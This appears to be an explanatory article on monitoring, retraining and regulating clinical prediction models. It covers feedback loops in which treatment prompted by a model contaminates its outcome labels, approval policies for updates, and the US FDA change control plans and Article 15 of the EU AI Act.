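The chart raised more false alarms than intended when there were too few initial patients, but the rate approached the 10% target as the initial group grew. The false alarm rate also depended on the model. For a logistic regression that the researchers kept retraining while nothing else changed, the rate was close to 10% when the chart tested for changes in risk and 16% when it tested for changes in log odds (a transformation of risk that stretches out values near 0 and 1). For gradient boosted trees, a more flexible method, the rates were 19% and 24%. Some of these alarms were arguably justified, because the updated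 trees were not perfectly calibrated.

The effect of clinicians' trust depended on which patients' risks changed. In the over-trust simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When risks changed most among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to raise an alarm than when clinicians ignored the scores. When risks changed just as much among low-risk patients, over-trust made little difference and may have shortened the delay.

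Among the hypothetical surgical patients, 80 of the 400 at high risk initially get no extra drugs, so the hospital can check their scores against their outcomes. If anaesthetists came to treat 98% of the high-risk group, only eight untreated patients would remain, and the hospital would need ten times as many operations to collect the same evidence. The calculator's advice could become badly outdated for the patients whose care it affects most.

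Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, it postponed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, the updates often corrected the model before the chart had enough evidence to raise an alarm, and fewer than half of the simulated runs ended in one. Feng and colleagues describe this as a race between monitoring and updating, and the absence of an alarm is good if the updates have already corrected the model.

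In the simulation where nothing changed, however, the models were trained only on untreated patients, so outcomes prevented by treatment could not contaminate their labels. If a hospital retrained the nausea calculator on all patients, the high-risk group's score would fall to 36%, even though untreated patients in the group would still have a 60% risk. The chart should eventually detect this gap if some high-risk patients still go untreated, so it could warn a hospital about contaminated retraining as well as about changes in its patients.

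The researchers use separate groups of patients for retraining and monitoring, because using the same outcomes for both would break an assumption of the method. Each task therefore has less data.

### Running the chart through the COVID-19 pandemic

Feng and colleagues then applied the method to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a random forest on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and left it unchanged. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They used the first 200 patients to set up the chart and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

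The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its rise suggested that the change began in May. The researchers offer three possible explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection had affected many patients' general health. The chart cannot show which of these caused the alarm. The change in drug practice could have caused it without any change in the patients, because the "untreated" group includes people who received one drug. If more people in that group began to receive one drug instead of none, the group's nausea rate would fall.

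In a second run, the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the records for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The AUC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63 with retraining, and the chart raised no alarm. The two runs are hard to compare, so the lack of an alarm may not mean that retraining worked. With fewer records available for monitoring, setting up the second chart took from July 2019 to October 2020, a period that included May 2020, the first chart's estimate of when the change began. If the records had already changed during setup, the second chart's baseline would have included part of the change.

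The AUC is still poor after the recovery, at 0.63. A calculator that barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients may not be worth using, even if it is well calibrated.

The test was retrospective, so the calculator had no influence on who got the drugs. The researchers also had to assume conditional exchangeability. The study therefore shows that the chart can detect a change in real hospital records, but not how well it works when anaesthetists follow the scores.

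### Other monitoring designs and their costs

A hospital with few untreated high-risk patients has to get its evidence in another way.

| Design | What it needs | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of untreated patients | Untreated patients at each level of risk | Slow where clinicians treat nearly everyone |
| Withholding scores at random | Ethical approval | Some patients miss care the score would have prompted |
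| Randomising the treatment | Genuine willingness to accept either option | Some patients get care their clinician would not have chosen |
| Modelling clinicians' decisions | Records of what influenced each decision | Estimates become unstable or impossible under a strict threshold |
| Earlier surrogate outcome | An early event that reflects the later one | Treatment may change the early event too |
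| Pausing the intervention | A period without it | Every patient goes without, and its staff need other work |
| Using trial data | A randomised control group | Trials are expensive and their data become outdated |

In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) consider randomly withholding the score for some patients to be the best option statistically. The hold-out patients proposed for retraining work the same way, but here the purpose is to measure performance. In the nausea example, withholding the score for 50 high-risk patients would cause at most 12 extra cases of nausea, because 40 of them would otherwise get drugs that halve a 60% risk. Withholding a score for septic shock would be much harder to defend. The researchers also note that hospital quality improvement usually allows only minor variations on standard care.

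Surrogate outcomes shorten the wait for results, but they don't remove the effect of treatment. If a model predicts survival to 30 days, a hospital can monitor how well it predicts survival to five days and investigate sooner if those predictions get worse. Feng and colleagues argue that the surrogate need not meet the strict standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm is less serious in monitoring. But if an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient's life on the second day, it changes the five-day outcome as well as the 30-day one.

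### Modelling what clinicians do

A hospital can use inverse probability weighting, as in the radiotherapy example, instead of looking only at untreated patients with the same score. Each of the 80 untreated high-risk patients would then count as five people. If anaesthetists treated 98% of the group, each untreated patient would count as 50, and a few unusual outcomes could cause or prevent an alarm. The weights also become outdated when clinicians' trust in the calculator changes.

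Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, compared this approach with several others on a hypothetical nausea calculator that predicts the risk both with and without drugs. Since nausea is not life-threatening, they also considered assigning the drugs at random. Weighting without randomisation required a preliminary study of how clinicians responded to the calculator, during which nobody monitored its performance.

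In a simulation, risk rose among 40% of patients. A chart that ignored the calculator's effect on treatment did badly. Charts that tested for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients, without using weights, detected the rise most often. Weighted averages performed worst when the risk rose among patients who received the drugs, because some of the weights were extreme.

Randomisation sped up detection in half of the cases, those where the risk changed for treated patients. It slowed detection when the risk changed for untreated patients, because it left fewer patients untreated than the clinicians would have. The researchers prefer randomisation for protection against the worst delays and ordinary records for convenience. However, the simulated charts were set up with advance information about which group's risk would change, so detection might take longer in a real hospital.

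A strict threshold rule makes weighting impossible, as at the cancer centre, because everyone on the same side of the threshold gets the same care. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer follow-up calls to every patient above a fixed readmission score.

One suggestion is to use data from randomised trials that hospitals have already run. The control group shows how well a model predicts outcomes without treatment, but using only that group leaves out the data from treated patients. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups can lead to choosing the wrong model, because the average can be higher for a model that gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps least. Those patients still have events when treated, so the model looks accurate.

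Chen and colleagues correct for this in two ways and average the results. The first counts each treated patient partly as an event and partly as a non-event. If the control group suggests that a patient had a 40% risk without treatment, that patient counts as 0.4 of an event and 0.6 of a non-event. The second starts from the recorded outcomes and adds back the events that treatment probably prevented. If treatment lowered the patient's risk from 40% to 20%, it adds 0.2 of an event. On artificial and real datasets, the combined method identified the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. It depends on good estimates of risk and treatment effect, which are hard to get from a small trial.

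*Regression discontinuity*, a method from economics and medicine, can show whether acting on the score helps patients, without withholding scores from a random group. It compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who have almost the same risk but get different care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends the method to models and thresholds that change over time. The method reveals little about patients far above the threshold, who are often the sickest.

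### False signs that a model is failing

Some apparent declines in a model's performance have nothing to do with treatment. Davis and colleagues examined a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. For about a year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have the outcome. From February 2021 on, the monthly median was 136, because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the median was still 22.

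Monitoring results for a readmission model at the same hospital were harder to interpret. In the last year of monitoring, recorded readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. Vanderbilt used the model to measure quality of care, so the fall could have meant that care was improving or that the model was becoming miscalibrated. Some patients might also have been readmitted to other hospitals, where Vanderbilt would not have counted them.

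A software change can have a similar effect. If a hospital renames a blood test in its records and the model no longer receives the result, its predictions get worse even though the model is still sound. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends that a team track planned changes to software, coding and clinical guidelines so that it can repair the inputs in advance. Retraining would be the wrong response because the new model would learn to do without a useful test.

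### What a hospital should log

A hospital can tell these explanations apart only if it knows what happened after each prediction. Feng and colleagues list ways that records of the nausea calculator could mislead, which a hospital can use to decide what to log.

| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Whether performance changed after an update |
| Score, inputs and time of calculation | What the model predicted with the data available at the time |
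| Whether and when a clinician saw the score | Whether the score could have affected care |
| Treatment given, and when | Which outcomes treatment may have changed |
| Who or what produced the label, and whether they knew the score | Whether the label is independent of the model |

The hospital should store the original score instead of recalculating it later, when the record may contain results that were missing at the time. It should also record who saw the score, because anaesthetists might use the calculator only for difficult cases, or only for patients they think it suits. Its accuracy for those patients would then be a poor guide to its accuracy for everyone else.

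Even for an outcome as simple as nausea, a nurse who knows that a patient is at high risk may ask about it more often and record more of it. Software that searches the notes for cases would then copy that bias into the labels. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier update of a model for delirium in intensive care in which the assessors did not know the model's predictions.

A log of actions also provides the measure of adherence that Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. If teams ignore most of the septic shock model's alerts, treatment can't explain much of a fall in the model's apparent accuracy. High adherence doesn't prove that the treatment worked, though, because the data would look the same if teams were responding promptly to false alarms.

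Nobody can tell from the log what a clinician would have done without the score. The log also omits reasons for treatment that nobody recorded, such as a patient's travel sickness that led an anaesthetist to give the drugs. It makes the assumptions behind monitoring easier to examine, but a hospital still needs some randomisation to test them.

### Leaving a model alone, recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing it

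With such a log, the hospital in the nausea example could analyze the 620 patients who got no extra drugs separately. The calculator predicts 48 cases of nausea among the 80 at high risk and 108 among the 540 at low risk. The table shows three possible results, assuming the untreated patients are representative of others with the same score.

| Cases among 80 high-risk patients | Cases among 540 low-risk patients | Likely meaning | Response |
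|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (60%) | 108 (20%) | The calculator is sound | Leave it alone |
| 60 (75%) | 135 (25%) | All risks are a quarter higher | Recalibrate |
| 30 (38%) | 160 (30%) | The score hardly separates the groups | Investigate, then retrain |

In the first case, the drugs prevented the 102 cases missing from the full record. In the second, the ranking is intact, so multiplying each risk by 1.25 is enough. This pattern is common. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study in which models of acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well while their predicted risks became inaccurate.

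In the third case, recalibration can't restore the model's lost ability to rank patients by risk. The hospital should first check for a broken input or a new group of patients. If it finds neither, it can retrain on untreated patients or model the effect of treatment. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on recent patients often does no better than recalibration, discards what the old model had learned and can overfit, especially in a small hospital. Guan and colleagues add that an updated model may get worse at recognising rare conditions it used to handle well.

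Hospitals can't choose the right response from a statistical alarm alone, because with enough patients a chart will detect a difference too small to affect anyone's treatment. Davis and colleagues want hospitals to give more weight to errors near the threshold where clinicians change their decisions. If that threshold is 50%, an error that changes a patient's estimated risk from 52% to 48% can matter more than one that changes it from 90% to 80%.

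Withdrawing the model makes sense when it is causing harm or when no available update restores acceptable performance. Hospitals may have to withdraw a commercial product sooner, because the licence can forbid them to recalibrate or retrain it. Feng and colleagues want someone other than the vendor to do the monitoring, since a vendor has a conflict of interest in judging its own product.

Withdrawing a sound model can also harm patients. In the nausea example, up to 102 more of every 1,000 patients would have nausea if anaesthetists stopped giving the extra drugs. A short suspension would at least show whether the predictions had been right, because recorded cases would then rise towards the predicted 360. A hospital might accept the extra nausea for a few weeks to test the calculator, but it would need evidence from the log or a trial before it switched off the alerts from a septic shock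 model.

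## US and European rules for updating medical AI

A hospital that wants a commercial model retrained depends on the maker, which may need a regulator's permission first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only locked algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed each significant change separately. In 2019 it proposed letting makers get planned changes approved in advance, and Congress made this law in December 2022. The EU's AI Act includes a rule about feedback loops.

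### What a US change control plan contains

A maker submits a predetermined change control plan as part of its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often updates will occur. It also states whether software will install them automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
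- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release an update without a new submission if the plan describes the change and the maker follows the protocol. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients to improve accuracy can qualify, but changing the device's intended use cannot.

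One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both targets, the maker can release it. If the model also turns out to predict deterioration before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that.

In another example, the maker of ventilator software must also file a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the label that counts as the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. A maker that discovered contaminated labels halfway through a plan and wanted to switch to records from hold-out patients would probably have to go back to the FDA too, unless its plan already allowed the switch.

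An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

The FDA issued the current edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The page summary for the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that this edition also contains a decision flowchart, example scenarios and testing expectations.

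### Retraining data, reference labels and monitoring

The 2024 edition includes a long list of questions for makers. The FDA asks what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a detected drift, and how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that measured performance reflects current patients and care. But the device could have contaminated the newer records by influencing the clinical decisions they contain.

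Makers must keep test data away from the people developing the model. This prevents developers from fitting the model to the test, but it does not correct labels that were contaminated before they entered the test set.

The 2024 edition has no passage on labels influenced by the device, but two of its questions come close to the subject. The first is what information clinicians had when they set the reference standard. A full answer would show whether they had seen the AI's output. The second is whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. Copied labels produce a positive correlation, so a maker that answered carefully would find the problem. The second question doesn't cover averted outcomes, because neither the device nor the record of what happened to the patient is in error.

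The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance after each update. It asks how they will track misdiagnoses, detect declines in performance for particular groups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version. It does not explain how to tell a failing device from one that prevents the outcome it predicts, which was the problem with the nausea calculator.

In 2025 the FDA published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a request for public comments. It followed an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, according to the FDA's announcement. *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an article from In Compliance Magazine, lists the topics, which include sources of data after release, triggers for action and how people interact with the AI. Comments were due by 1 December.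 The FDA stated that the document did not set out proposed or final regulatory expectations, so it gave manufacturers no new duties.

### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Even with correct labels, a series of approved updates can make a model worse. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be "non-inferior", meaning no worse than an existing drug by more than a set margin. If researchers compare each new drug with the most recent one, small losses can add up.

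Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk for software, which makers can change much more often than drugs. They call an update acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a margin ε and at least one measure improves:

*m*ₖ(new) ≥ *m*ₖ(old) − ε for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(new) > *m*ₖ(old) for at least one.

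Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the margin is five points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, which leaves both at 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the model is worse than the original on both measures. If the updates keep alternating this way, both measures are at 73.75% after ten updates in total.

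The researchers simulated this pattern and several others under six approval policies:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** compares each update with the last approved version.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the original version.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, here to 0.2 over 15 time points. Each proposed update uses up part of that allowance, so ten proposals sharing it equally could each have a 2% chance of wrongful approval.
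- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) is similar, but the maker earns back some of the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark.
- **Fixed** never updates the model.

The next table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, the proposed models gradually get worse, as in the example. In the second, they improve for a while, then alternately worsen and improve. In the third, the maker retrains on a growing dataset.

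| Policy | Gradual decline, final version | Ups and downs, final version | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Ends up uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Reset allowed the gradual decline, approving about nine updates and losing about seven points of both sensitivity and specificity. Baseline prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, because the models had improved so much by then that even a poor update could beat the original. BAC and BABR avoided both failures but approved good updates more slowly. With growing data, every policy that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity of at least 95%, but the strict policies left patients with a less accurate model for longer.

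The FDA wants makers to compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This combines Baseline and Reset, and should catch the gradual decline in the example. But a model that had first improved from 70% to 80% could lose most of that gain through a series of small trades between sensitivity and specificity. Each update could be acceptable compared with the last version and still better than the original. BAC would be more likely to stop this because it also compares the update with the best earlier version.

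These results assume that the patient population stays the same. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, BAC approved bad updates and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that still control errors when the data shift.

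The policies also need correct labels. Feng and colleagues note that the correct answer for a blood test for cancer may be impossible to measure, because the result changes what patients and doctors do, but their simulations do not include this problem.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. It requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and makers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when people interact with them.

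The fourth paragraph covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Makers must keep "possibly biased outputs" from affecting the system's later inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Article 15 should therefore apply to high-risk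 medical AI from August 2028, unless the EU changes how the Act treats medical devices. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had the same feedback rule in August 2026, after the Omnibus took effect.

The rule leaves two questions open. The first is what "continue to learn" means, which Article 15 does not define. A model that retrains itself on a ward every night clearly continues to learn, but a maker that retrains a model in its own offices and releases a new version every year could argue that each version is locked. The second is what counts as a biased output. A wrong mark that a radiologist copies from a scan into the report is one, but a correct sepsis warning is not, even though the treatment it prompts can contaminate the next training set just as badly. The more general duty of resilience might cover both cases, but it does not mention training data.

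Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the provisions of Article 15 and expect difficulties in applying them. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not itself set a test for feedback loops.

### A sepsis update under both sets of rules

Suppose a maker wants to retrain the sepsis alert from the first worked example. As with the FDA's intensive care alarm, the goal is to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within five points of the original. The maker tests the new version on 10,000 patients from hospitals that use the old one.

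The figures are ten times those in the earlier example. The old version flags 800 of the 1,000 patients who would develop sepsis if it were not in use, and 1,800 of the other 9,000. The test record contains 980 sepsis cases, because treatment prevents 200 of the 1,000 and clinicians wrongly record another 180.

Suppose the 200 prevented cases were all patients with urinary infections. The new version has learned from similar records that such patients stay well, so it no longer flags them. It also stops flagging 200 others with these infections who would never have developed sepsis. Otherwise, it behaves like the old version.

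| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the test record | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| False positive rate in the test record | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 17.8% |

Here "true" means measured against what would have happened without the alert. The new version misses twice as many patients who need treatment, but it passes the test easily. The 200 prevented cases are recorded as patients without sepsis, so the new version is scored as correct when it doesn't flag them. It would also be acceptable under any of the comparisons Feng and colleagues studied, because its measured sensitivity is unchanged and its measured specificity is higher. Bio-creep would take several updates to cause as much harm as this single update does.

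The two sets of rules would require different evidence.

| Evidence | US change control plan | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Specific change, methods and pass marks | Not covered in this article |
| Test data | Kept from developers, representative, usually from other sites | Not covered in this article |
| Labels | A justified reference standard | Not covered in this article |
| Accuracy | Comparison with the original and latest versions | Levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
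| Feedback loops | No specific requirement | Reduction and mitigation, if the system continues to learn |
| After release | Monitoring plan, with possible return to an earlier version | Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |

Under the US plan, whether the update passes could depend on where the test patients came from. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If those sites do not use the alert, sensitivity measured on their records falls from 80% to 60%, and the update fails. If they do use it, the maker can follow every step and the update can still pass.

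In Europe, the maker could declare a sensitivity of 79.6% from the same test. If the feedback rule applied, the maker would also have to explain how it had reduced the feedback loop, and this test alone would not be enough. But an assessor would have to recognise that the test labels were contaminated to see this, and the maker could argue that the rule did not apply because annual retraining is not continued learning or because the alert's correct warnings were not biased outputs.

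Monitoring would eventually reveal the harm. Patients with urinary infections would no longer get early treatment, and another 200 in every 10,000 patients would develop sepsis without a warning. Recorded sensitivity would then fall to 66% (780 of 1,180 cases). A plan that required reverting to the old version at that point would limit the harm, but a test on hold-out patients could have prevented it. Blinded review of the old charts would correct the 180 copied diagnoses but would not identify which patients the alert had saved.

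### Locked models, planned updates or continuous learning

The FDA now accepts planned updates but is more cautious about automatic ones. It will consider plans that let software install changes by itself, though it says these are more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the model can change. It also recommends that plans contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. Citeline's *Future PCCP Training Coming In Finalized Documents, FDA DHCoE Deputy Director Says* quotes a description of the plans as one of the "most significant regulatory advances over the last decade", but adds that the FDA needs more training to apply them consistently. The EU does not prohibit continuous learning, but makers who use it must address the feedback it creates.

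The FDA reports strong interest in change control plans since 2019. Makers like the plans because they save repeated applications, but this is not evidence that planned updates are safer. Feng and colleagues point out that makers of medical products have sometimes introduced changes with no real benefit in order to hinder competitors, extend patents or sell a supposedly improved product. Their simulations therefore allow makers to propose harmful updates.

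*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends retraining only after an investigation has found the cause of a decline in performance, and never as an automatic response to every shift. It also recommends that a named person approve each version and that there be a plan for returning to the previous one. Such an investigation would help with the sepsis alert if the investigators checked whether treatment had changed the labels, but the paper does not discuss labels influenced by AI.

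A locked model avoids bad updates but can become outdated, and it keeps influencing the records that a later model will learn from. Even so, in the hold-out simulations described earlier, keeping the old model was better than retraining it naively. Planned updates are easier to defend than continuous learning because someone can check each version before it is used on patients, provided the test labels are sound. Feng and colleagues found that even their strict policies could not control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing improvement. They suggest that human experts could fully review the model every couple of years, with automatic approval of smaller updates in between. For a sepsis alert, that review would need records from patients whose clinicians had not seen its warnings.
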